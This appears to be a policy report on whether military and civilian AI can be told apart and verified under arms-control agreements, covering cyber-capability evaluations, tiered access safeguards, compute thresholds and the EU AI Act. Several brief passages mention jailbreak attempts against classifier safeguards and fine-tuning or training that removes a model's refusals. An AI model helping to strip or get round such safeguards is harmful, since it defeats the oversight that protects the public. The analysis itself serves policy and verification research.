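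Vaynman and Volpe excluded enabling technologies such as microprocessors and electricity, which affects how far the forecast can be relied on. Most of the excluded technologies are widely integrated, and their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. No arms-control agreement limits any of them, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. But the two authors recognise that states would gain little from limiting such technologies, so the lack of treaties is weak evidence about whether one is possible. If frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, states would have much more to gain from limiting it, and the record of earlier enabling technologies would be a poor guide.

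### Scoring four layers of AI

"AI" covers things as different as a file of model weights and a data center, so the theory is easier to apply to one layer at a time. The table scores four layers on Vaynman and Volpe's attributes. The scores are illustrative and do not come from Vaynman and Volpe.

| | Model weights | Large training cluster | Single AI chip | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
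| Physical properties | Same file for every user | Easy to see, but similar for every user | Same part for every buyer | Distinctive military sites, but invisible software |
| Development pathway | Shared until fine-tuning | Shared | Shared | Mostly military, perhaps starting from a commercial model |
| Doctrine and deployment | Visible only to whoever runs the servers | Owner and location give some clues | Depends on the machine around it | Military sites only |
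| Speed of conversion | Hours or days | As soon as the next job starts | Immediate | Slow if the armed forces test it properly |
| Pervasiveness | Very wide | Few sites with one main task | Very wide | Very narrow |
| Marginal cost | Almost nothing per copy | Very high | About $30,000 | High |
| Result | Dead zone | Hard to tell apart, fairly niche | Dead zone | Easy to tell apart, niche |

Model weights are hard to identify as military or civilian by any attribute. A company can train a model for civilian customers, and a ministry can adapt it for military use with a small amount of its own data.

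A single chip doesn't show whether its use is military or civilian, but a large number of chips in one place is more informative. The Centre for Future Generations notes that several American universities have 100 to 300 Nvidia H100 chips for academic research, so owning some advanced chips is not a sign of a dangerous project. They have far more than the 16 H100s that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. A limit low enough to cover small secret projects will therefore also cover a lot of ordinary scientific research.

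A large training cluster resembles a uranium enrichment plant: both are expensive and fairly rare, and outsiders can find them but cannot see what they are for. The theory would predict modest prospects for an agreement, with intrusive inspections. The comparison fails if the data centre also serves thousands of customers, because an inspector would be close to the data of hospitals, banks and perhaps the armed forces. That would move the site towards the dead zone.

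Whether inspectors must tell military and civilian uses apart also depends on what a treaty limits. To enforce a ban on all large training runs, inspectors must distinguish training from running a finished model, but they don't need to establish whom the new model is for. Under a civilian regime with a military exemption, they would need to establish that, so this part of verification would be harder than under a regime that treats military and civilian models the same.

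The scores are misleading for AI in nuclear command, which seems to have the best prospects of the four. Distinguishability, as Vaynman and Volpe define it, measures whether a military activity can pass for a civilian one, not whether a rival can detect a particular forbidden activity inside a military site. A missile-warning centre is obviously military, but the parties to a treaty would need to establish whether its software contains an AI model and what that model does, and outsiders cannot see either.

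### Making general models easier to tell apart

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, also finds that the answer depends on the layer. Alan Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, follows a model from its inputs to its use and rates distinguishability along the way:

- very low for algorithms;
- low for data;
- low to medium for computing power;
- medium for software; and
- high for military hardware.

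The data used to fine-tune a model is better evidence of the developer's plans than the data used for its initial training, which is too broad to reveal much. A model fine-tuned on satellite images of missile launchers, for example, is probably not meant for ordinary commercial use. Satellites and other sensors might detect that a data centre is training a large model from its heavy use of electricity and water and the heat it gives off, but they would not reveal who the model is for.

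Hickey's dilemma is that the same models raise civilian productivity and strengthen armed forces, so states will want them throughout the economy while their rivals struggle to judge what they are for. More general models make this worse. A narrow system can reassure countries whose weapons it can't counter. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but does poorly against longer-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed an American plan to rely on Aegis because it posed little threat to Russia's missiles. A general model that predicts the paths of medium-range missiles may also be able to predict those of longer-range ones, so the software would no longer provide that reassurance, although the interceptors' limited range still would.

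Hickey also suggests measuring how much of an improvement in civilian AI carries over to military work. If a new model is 10% better at ordinary programming and 8% better at breaking into networks, the ratio of military to civilian improvement is 0.8. A ratio close to 1 means that military abilities improve about as much as civilian ones. In 2024 Hickey thought the ratio was low because models were not reliable enough for most military work, and armed forces would need time to test them and train their staff.

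He draws his remedies partly from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It worked, in his view, because Washington and Moscow agreed that certain missiles were destabilising and were confident that they could recognise them. Hickey proposes four measures for AI:

1. Agree on red lines, such as a ban on models that can copy themselves.
2. Share the results of tests, at first among allies, and later let rivals test each other's models under a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies".
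3. Use AI to analyse satellite images and other intelligence for signs of violations.
4. Limit the weapons and delivery systems to which states may connect a model.

Hickey also considers steering military and economic models towards different specialities, so that each would be poor at the other's work. This would do the most to create a real difference between them, but developers have little reason to cooperate because customers value a model that can do many things. He admits that limiting weapons is more practical than limiting how general models are.

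A ban on AI self-replication could apply to companies and armies alike, so it would not require telling them apart. Limits on weapons would help with drones and missiles but not with hacking, which needs no special hardware. Mutual testing would reveal what a model can do, but a state could show its rival one model and use another.

Hickey thinks using AI for monitoring is the most promising measure, though he says there is too little research on it. Analysts now have more satellite and sensor data than they can study, and a model could search it for unusual patterns. A cheater would have to fake several kinds of evidence at once. But AI also makes false text and images easier to produce, and Hickey does not know which effect will be larger.

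### Evidence from cyber capability

Hacking is now the best test of how far civilian and military capabilities overlap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

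In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting a single weakness. No model could solve these exercises before April 2025.

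A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to say exactly how much better the newer version is, but AISI concludes that later versions of one model can differ noticeably in ability. A rival who knows a model's name may therefore still not know what it can do.

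These results do not show that the models could break into a well-defended ministry. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start. The simulations had no staff trying to stop the attack, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

They do show how closely civilian and military hacking overlap, because a security consultant and an intelligence service would follow many of the same 32 steps. AI can also turn knowledge of a flaw into an attack very quickly. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

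OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra points the same way. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first time the company had given it to a model. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

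- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help; or
- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a file let it run commands on the computer. It also gained full control of an operating system, starting from an ordinary user account. OpenAI was testing its own product, so independent confirmation would be useful, but the targets were harder than AISI's undefended networks.

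Neither condition depends on the user or the purpose. For hacking, Hickey's ratio now looks much closer to 1 than it did in 2024, though nobody has measured it. This also weakens the objection that AI falls outside Vaynman and Volpe's data set. A model that can carry out an attack is now more than a component of someone else's weapon, and cyber weapons were already in the dead zone.

Other military uses may remain easier to separate. Hickey points out that a drone needs a small model that can navigate and react without waiting for a distant data centre, while an office assistant needs broad knowledge and can use a large model. The overlap is probably greatest in hacking, research and planning, where soldiers and civilians do similar work on similar computers.

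### Access controls as a dividing line

Developers have begun to sell different levels of access to one model. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The two products use the same underlying model and have the same price, but they have different safeguards against misuse.

Fable uses classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or seems to be an attempt to copy Fable's abilities into another model, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company removed the hacking safeguards from Mythos 5. It also planned a version for selected biologists that would keep the hacking safeguards but remove those on biology and chemistry. Anthropic's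 *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the successors to these models, as two configurations of one model.

OpenAI varies access to Astra by account. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company considers high-risk. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and it planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

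These controls seem to work fairly well against criminals. Outsiders who were offered a reward for defeating Fable's safeguards spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no general method, although AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Further classifiers may stop some of the rest. Anthropic also keeps records of all use of its most capable models for 30 days, which could help investigators find out what a customer was doing.

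AI companies give fuller access to customers they trust than to everyone else. According to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to certain US organisations, for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Axios reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to vetted researchers, companies and "government partners". The more powerful kind of model was available both to Epic, which tested hospital software with Mythos, and to the NSA, which reportedly adapts it for attacks. A Chinese hospital would probably get only the public version. From Beijing's perspective, this arrangement separates Americans and their partners from everyone else more clearly than it separates civilian users from military ones.

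Tiered access may even make military uses harder to recognise. Anyone can test Fable, but testing it reveals little about what Mythos will do for a trusted customer. Hickey lists uncertainty about a model's abilities among the factors that reduce distinguishability. A rival that sees only the restricted version has to guess what the other version can do, and will probably assume the worst.

The missiles of the 1970s suggest that a better dividing line would need to be visible to rivals and hard to change quickly. Silos could be seen from space, were expensive to build, and could not be turned into civilian launch centres overnight. A rival cannot see a safeguard setting, and the developer can change it almost at once. A government could also order a company to remove the safeguards, or obtain the weights and train the safeguards away. Access controls therefore help a regulator who can demand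 a company's records tell military and civilian uses apart, but they hardly help another state do so.

Governments could make the separation more visible by running military models only in dedicated data centres with their own chips. Rivals would then know where most military work took place, and armies would have less reason to put their software in buildings that also serve hospitals. This would cost more and would not stop anyone from copying a civilian model into the military centre. It would help with rules about where armed forces use AI, but not with limits on how capable their models may be.

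### What would settle the question

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers could test. They could collect records of power use, network traffic and job sizes from data centres whose customers they already know, then ask inspectors to identify the military work. If the inspectors did little better than chance, a boundary based on use would be unworkable from such records alone. Researchers could then add more revealing evidence, such as the fine-tuning data, to find out how much inspectors would need to see.

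Inspectors would have to be very accurate, because most computing is civilian. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs are military and that inspectors judge 90% of each kind correctly. They would flag nine military jobs and 99 civilian ones, so only about one in twelve flagged jobs would be military. For half the flagged jobs to be military, inspectors could wrongly flag no more than about 1% of the civilian jobs.

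Researchers could also compare a standard commercial model with one that experts had adapted for military work, and record the time, data and computation the adaptation took. If a few days of fine-tuning produced most of the benefit, civilian and military models would be almost interchangeable. If it took a year and a large amount of secret data, rivals would have more time to notice, and the data would be a natural target for controls. Anthropic engineers have reportedly worked at the NSA, which suggests that some adaptation is necessary but doesn't show how much difference it makes.

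Whether military and civilian uses can be told apart could also change, as it did for missiles and satellites. Military AI will become easier to recognise if armed forces turn to specialised models on their own hardware, and harder if they keep buying the same general models as everyone else. Procurement contracts and the construction of military data centres would give early evidence of which they are choosing.

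## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets

A government might refuse to prove that it was keeping an AI agreement, even if it could, because the evidence that reassured rivals could also show them where its data centres are vulnerable or how its best laboratories work. This problem has already stopped several agreements on older weapons.

### Why arms control is rare

Countries that arm against each other often end up poorer and no safer, so they could gain from agreeing to arm less. Yet such agreements are rare, and the world spent about 2.2% of its output on its militaries in 2016. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because a country can prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they like, and they ask why countries so seldom do that.

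Inspectors with free access also see things unrelated to the agreement, such as empty ammunition stores or a leader's security arrangements. Monitoring therefore has to make cheating so likely to be detected that nobody tries it, while revealing so little else that the monitoring country would rather keep the agreement than attack or build up its own forces. If no level of access does both, the two countries will not agree.

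Coe and Vaynman express the requirement to expose cheating as an inequality. Without the small discount they apply to future gains, a country will not cheat if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons project succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes the project if it doesn't succeed. S is the country's loss when the agreement ends, G is its gain from the weapon, and k is the cost of the project. The left side includes λ because a successful project also ends the agreement once others learn of the weapon.

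Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. If the project has a 10% chance of success, monitoring needs at least a 33% chance of exposing it. If the project has a 20% chance of success, monitoring needs about an 88% chance. Now suppose that inspections with more than a 50% chance of exposing a project would reveal enough to make an attack tempting. The two countries could then agree to limit a slower weapon, with a 10% chance of success, but not a faster one, with a 20% chance. This is discouraging for AI, since a developer may need only a few months to train a model.

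If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected country could allow as much access as its rival wanted.

Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam, and the CIA, which was trying to overthrow him, had agents in the inspection teams. US officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. A government that refuses to open a data centre may likewise be hiding something the agreement allows.

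Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because inspectors would have found that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against Germany, and inspections would have shown the French how little Britain could do to keep that promise.

In the talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials dropped the demand after considering what Soviet inspectors would see in US factories. They later proposed to monitor a single Soviet missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments accepted that risk.

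Better inspection methods were probably not the only reason for that success, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime and wanted to spend less on weapons. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that, in general, how inspectors would enforce an agreement matters only once both sides are open to one. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why willing governments may still fail, which is the more useful question for anyone designing an AI agreement.

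Three things may make it easier to check compliance without exposing secrets. A neutral organisation can inspect both sides and report only whether each complies, if both sides trust it. Better sensors can replace visits. Open societies also have less to lose from inspection, because outsiders already know more about them. For example, large American data centres are fairly easy to find in permits and company reports, so the United States would reveal less than China by declaring its own.

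### Three inspections or seven

Even when both sides accept inspections, they have to decide how many are enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven.

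Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, recalls the dispute in an August 2026 essay for War on the Rocks. He points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Suppose that 20 tremors a year remained unexplained and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 15% chance of finding it with three visits and 35% with seven. Seismologists could improve these odds by reducing the number of unexplained tremors, but a president would still have to decide whether 35% was enough.

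The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of a treaty for a complete ban, and those talks failed. Later that year they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance. Both countries kept testing underground until the early 1990s.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's work on the politics of nuclear verification. Scientists knew that a country might be able to muffle an underground nuclear explosion, but not how well this would work in practice. Opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Such disputes continued even as the science improved. An international group of experts spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, but the US Senate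 rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents still doubted that anyone could verify it.

### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley applies this history to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation, and could not carry out such a run without monitoring. The agreement would work like this:

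1. National law would oblige AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records of chip use that nobody could alter unnoticed.
2. A secretariat run by both countries would receive narrowly defined reports and compare them with inventories of chips and other evidence.
3. If the figures did not add up, the secretariat would ask to visit the site under agreed restrictions.
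4. The two governments would respond to a serious breach in ways they had settled beforehand.

This agreement requires much less than the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would prohibit large training runs. Both countries could train models of any size, but neither could surprise the other. Daley assumes both would value advance warning of the other's work more than the chance to work in secret.

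To check a declaration, the secretariat might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and for what kind of work. From this, it could also work out how quickly the country could expand its computing in a crisis and which sites serve the armed forces. Even very limited reports reveal something over time. The dates of training runs show how often a laboratory starts a new model, and gaps in chip use may show that its equipment is unreliable. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity records. It could also store them and analyse them years later with better AI, so a cautious government would have to allow for what a rival could learn from them in future.

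Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts access to its data centres, which makes the other side less sure that the government is complying. Politicians who dislike the agreement use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better analytical tools may not help, because software that finds a hidden training run can also extract more secrets from the same data.

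Nobody has yet negotiated an AI agreement of this kind, so the argument rests on historical comparison. In the missile talks of the 1980s, for example, both sides came to accept less evidence in return for better protection of their secrets. Opponents of a slowdown such as David Sacks already cite doubts about verification to argue against one. Wasil and colleagues expect how open states will be to depend on how dangerous they think AI is, so a serious accident might lead them to accept more transparency sooner than better sensors would.

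Daley would slow the process in two ways. He wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning they separate the evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected country could check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. He also wants experts from both sides to test the system before governments commit themselves, and to publish how uncertain the results are. Opponents would then find it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement came close. The nuclear experts' two decades would be far too slow for AI, so he suggests short rounds of tests, which could start unofficially.

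### What the proposed tools can establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper published by the US research institute RAND, is the most detailed survey of monitoring methods. It covers training and other work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors have to check that each declared job was what its operator claimed and that nobody ran an undeclared one. Ruling out undeclared jobs includes accounting for all the work in known data centres and making sure there are no secret data centres.

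| Tool | What it can establish | What it may also reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips a country has and where they are | How fast the country could expand its AI work |
| Tamper-evident log | That nobody has changed a record since the operator made it | When and how often a laboratory trains models |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a particular chip ran | Details of the software, if the design is poor |
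| Cryptographic proof | That a statement about recorded data is true | Very little beyond the statement |
| Re-running declared work | That a run produced the declared results | Training data and methods, unless the checking computers are secure |
| Power and network measurements | Whether activity fits the declaration | How busy a site is |
| Managed access | What is in a particular room or machine | Whatever the inspectors happen to see |

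**Inventories** are the most practical starting point, since new chips are fairly easy to follow from the few factories that make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners pledged to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The partners do not include Taiwan, which has the most important chip factories, or the Netherlands, which has the most important lithography company.

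Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to specific companies and attributed another 1.1 million to China. Smaller companies and unknown owners hold most of the rest. But Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with spies and legal powers could find more.

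In a **tamper-evident log**, each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain. The operator can keep the log and give the secretariat only the latest fingerprint. In a dispute, the operator shows the relevant entries, and inspectors check that they match the fingerprint. This proves that the record has not changed, but inspectors need other evidence that it was accurate when it was made.

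**Hardware attestation** might provide some of that evidence. A chip uses a secret key to sign a statement of the software it has loaded. Companies already use versions of this for computer security, but in a treaty the other side must trust whoever made the chip. Chinese officials would have good reason to ask what else an American company had built into it, and Baker and colleagues count one side's distrust of suppliers among the unsolved problems.

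**Cryptographic proofs** can reveal even less. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could show that the total in its log is below the threshold without disclosing the total. Proofs about simple totals are practical today, but proving every step of a large training run would take far more computation than the run itself. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he regards it as conjecture that such methods would protect a whole monitoring system against a determined state.

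A cheaper method is to re-run a random sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If 1% of the recorded steps were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^300 is roughly 0.95. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to decide how large a difference to accept. Someone also has to build the trusted computers, and the company has to allow its data onto them.

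Researchers have begun to test whether physical measurements can show what a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the electric current a chip draws with what its operator says it is doing. The measurements come from one type of Nvidia chip, the H200, and cover training, running finished models and work unrelated to AI. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), which tested older A100 chips, finds that power readings alone leave considerable uncertainty and that inspectors need further checks to reduce it. These results are encouraging, but they come from a few chips on a test bench, while a frontier cluster has tens of thousands of chips, along with cooling systems and many customers.

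Others look at the data that enter and leave a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record fingerprints of all this traffic without a processor that both sides trust. This could make suspicion of foreign chips less of an obstacle. Inspectors would still have to interpret the fingerprints, which cover only declared clusters and cannot show whether undeclared ones exist.

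Under **managed access**, a procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected country may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. In a data centre, inspectors might count the chips and check the seals on measuring devices without seeing a screen. States have decades of practice with this kind of visit, but not with most of the other tools.

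People can also provide evidence. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence are the methods closest to ready, because they need little new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also says low-tech methods are likely to be critical if governments need verification soon.

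Baker and colleagues describe plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, and conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI with confidence. They also say that many of the devices do not exist yet and that others have not been tested against attempts to defeat them. The 2026 experiments have done little to change this. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, also calls for more research and testing. Their collaboration is a small sign that experts in both countries could do this work together.

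### What happens to a fixed threshold

All these tools measure computation, but governments care about what a model can do. The relationship between them shifts as developers find better training methods.

An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If training achieves 40% of this, or 4 × 10^14, a run at a threshold of 10^26 operations needs 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work by a single chip. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so finishing in that time would take about 32,000 chips.

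Now suppose that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, while the chips and the 90 days stay the same:

| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 |

After two years, a developer could train an equally capable model with one ninth of the threshold and would not have to declare it. The result depends heavily on the rate of progress. If the required computation fell by only half each year, the developer would still need about 8,000 chips after two years.

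Smaller clusters are also harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Under the table's assumptions, the necessary cluster would fall below 10 megawatts after about 13 months. Informants and sales records could still lead inspectors to it, though a smaller site has fewer employees and leaves fewer traces.

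Governments could lower the threshold to keep covering the same capability. After two years, they would have to reduce it to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and many more organisations would have to declare their work. After four years, it would have to be so low that a university with 300 H100s could exceed it in about four months. The two countries could agree on a schedule of reductions in advance to avoid negotiating each year, but they would be guessing how fast training methods would improve.

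A fixed threshold could still work in an agreement meant to warn each country of the other's advances. The first developers to reach a new capability usually use very large amounts of computation, so China would probably learn of a major American advance, and vice versa. The threshold would not cover smaller developers who reached the same capability two years later. It is therefore better suited to preventing surprise between the two leading powers than to stopping dangerous models from spreading to other states or to criminals.

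Monitoring training compute would miss improvements that do not require a large training run, such as giving an existing model more time to work on an answer. Daley accepts this and calls training compute a warning indicator that the parties would have to revise. The warning also has to come before the run ends. If the secretariat discovers a 90-day run on day 100, the model already exists and its owner may have copied it.

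Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a falling threshold affects some parts of verification much more than others. Inspectors can still monitor known data centres, at greater cost, and track new chips from the factory. The search for hidden chips fails first. This is a reason to begin an inventory early, even before governments agree on limits, because inspectors won't have to search later for chips that were registered at the factory. Their analysis covers technical feasibility but not legal and political obstacles, which may well be harder to overcome.

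### What regulators and inspectors need to see

A civilian regulator and an arms-control inspector would want some of the same records for different reasons. The comparison below assumes that the regulator has no authority over the armed forces and that the inspector enforces a duty to declare large training runs.

| | Civilian regulator | Arms-control inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Could this model cause an accident or help a criminal? | Has the other country trained a large model in secret? |
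| Evidence needed | The model, safety tests, security measures and incident records | Numbers of chips, computation used, and the size and date of each large run |
| What can stay secret | Work in military data centres | What the model can do and how its developer trained it |
| Who receives the evidence | The company's own government | A rival, or a secretariat that the rival helps to run |
| If access is refused | A court can order it | The other country may suspect cheating and leave the agreement |

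The regulator has to look closely at a few companies. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, with about the same access as employees while a model is in training, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. In China, regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, and no outside evaluator has a right to remain in the laboratory during development.

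An arms control inspector needs less detail than a safety regulator but has to cover the whole country, including its armed forces. A perfect report on every company would not reassure China if the Pentagon had 50,000 uncounted chips. If an agreement limited what models can do, the inspector would also have to test the models, and would then need to know almost as much as the regulator.

### One monitoring system or two

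The main argument for a shared system is that safety regulators and arms control inspectors start with the same facts. Baker and colleagues find that most rules on large models pose much the same problem of establishing which models, data and code an operator used. Regulators and inspectors could share one register of chips and one set of meters. Companies would install the equipment once and keep one set of records. A single register would also make chips less likely to go unrecorded when, for example, a cloud company transferred them to a defence ministry.

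Domestic regulation could also test verification technology before a treaty depends on it. If American and Chinese regulators had each used tamper-evident logs for several years, both governments would know how often the logs failed. The technology could also have commercial uses. Baker and colleagues suggest that exporters might sell more chips abroad if they could check how buyers used them, rather than having to refuse sales to whole countries.

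Sharing records might also make companies and governments refuse to take part. A company has some legal protection for its secrets when its own regulator examines a training run, but much less if the same records might reach a secretariat with Chinese officials on its staff. The company's lawyers would probably advise it to tell the regulator as little as possible, and the regulator would then know less than it did before records were shared.

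Two figures that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a commercial data centre has 50,000 chips, and the regulator's records show that civilian customers use 38,000 of them. Anyone who saw both figures would know that the other 12,000 were either idle or used by the armed forces or intelligence services. If that number rose to 20,000 during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese analysts would notice. The US government could prevent this only by withholding one of the figures or keeping military work out of the data centre.

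The Iraqi case shows the risk of giving monitors a second purpose. Once Saddam believed that weapons inspectors were also working to overthrow him, he obstructed even visits that would have cleared him. AI companies might react similarly if safety inspectors also gathered evidence for a treaty, though the companies would have much less at stake. Baker and colleagues are also wary of monitoring devices that can switch chips off, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

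As a compromise, the same meters and logs could produce a detailed record for the national regulator and a much shorter one for the secretariat, perhaps only a statement that a site had carried out no undeclared run above the threshold. This separation, which Daley calls filterability, depends on technology that nobody has yet tested against a state. It would be easier if military work had its own buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that developers build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and other data centres, so that close monitoring would expose less.

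The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran divided access similarly. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors could closely monitor reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They think closer monitoring of the bases might have made the agreement unacceptable to Iran, since it could have helped the United States choose targets. For AI, the equivalent would be close monitoring of commercial data centres and much looser checks on military ones. A rival might accept this while companies own most of the chips, but not if armed forces began to train frontier models themselves.

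Neither the US nor the Chinese government is well equipped to collect such evidence. The main US federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. China's government has more power over its companies but divides the work among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of China's best experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a model.

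## Whether a military exemption defeats the safety rules

Critics of a separate civilian regime object that a military exemption leaves out some of the most dangerous models and lets companies and governments evade the rules for the rest. How serious this is depends on which duties the exemption removes. The EU AI Act is a good test case because it combines a broad military exclusion with safety duties for general-purpose models.

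### Four cases under the EU AI Act

The Act's strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test such a model, partly by attacking it to find flaws, and reduce any severe risks. It must also protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to the model itself once the developer sells or releases it in the EU, while the military exclusion mentions only AI systems, not models.

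| | Testing and reducing severe risks | Protecting the weights | Reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model sold to civilians and armed forces | Yes | Yes, for the company's copies | Yes, if the company hears of them |
| Civilian model adapted for military use | For the base model | For the company's copies of the base model | For the base model |
| Model trained only for the military | No | No | No |
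| Civilian laboratory whose work becomes classified | For models still on sale | For models still on sale | For models still on sale |

If a hospital and a defence ministry buy the same general-purpose model, the company has the same duties as if only the hospital had bought it. The EU AI Act does not cover the ministry's own use, so it does not require anyone to check that a person supervises the model there. The company's weakest duty is incident reporting, because a ministry that runs the model on classified servers may tell the company nothing, and the EU treaties let a member state withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security interests.

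**A civilian model adapted for military use.** Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations and a defence contractor fine-tunes it on military data. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, the contractor generally counts as the developer of a new model only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original computation, here about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The company's tests should still catch flaws that both versions share, but nobody has to test what the fine-tuning changed. The fine-tuning could, for example, remove the model's refusals without anyone breaking the Act.

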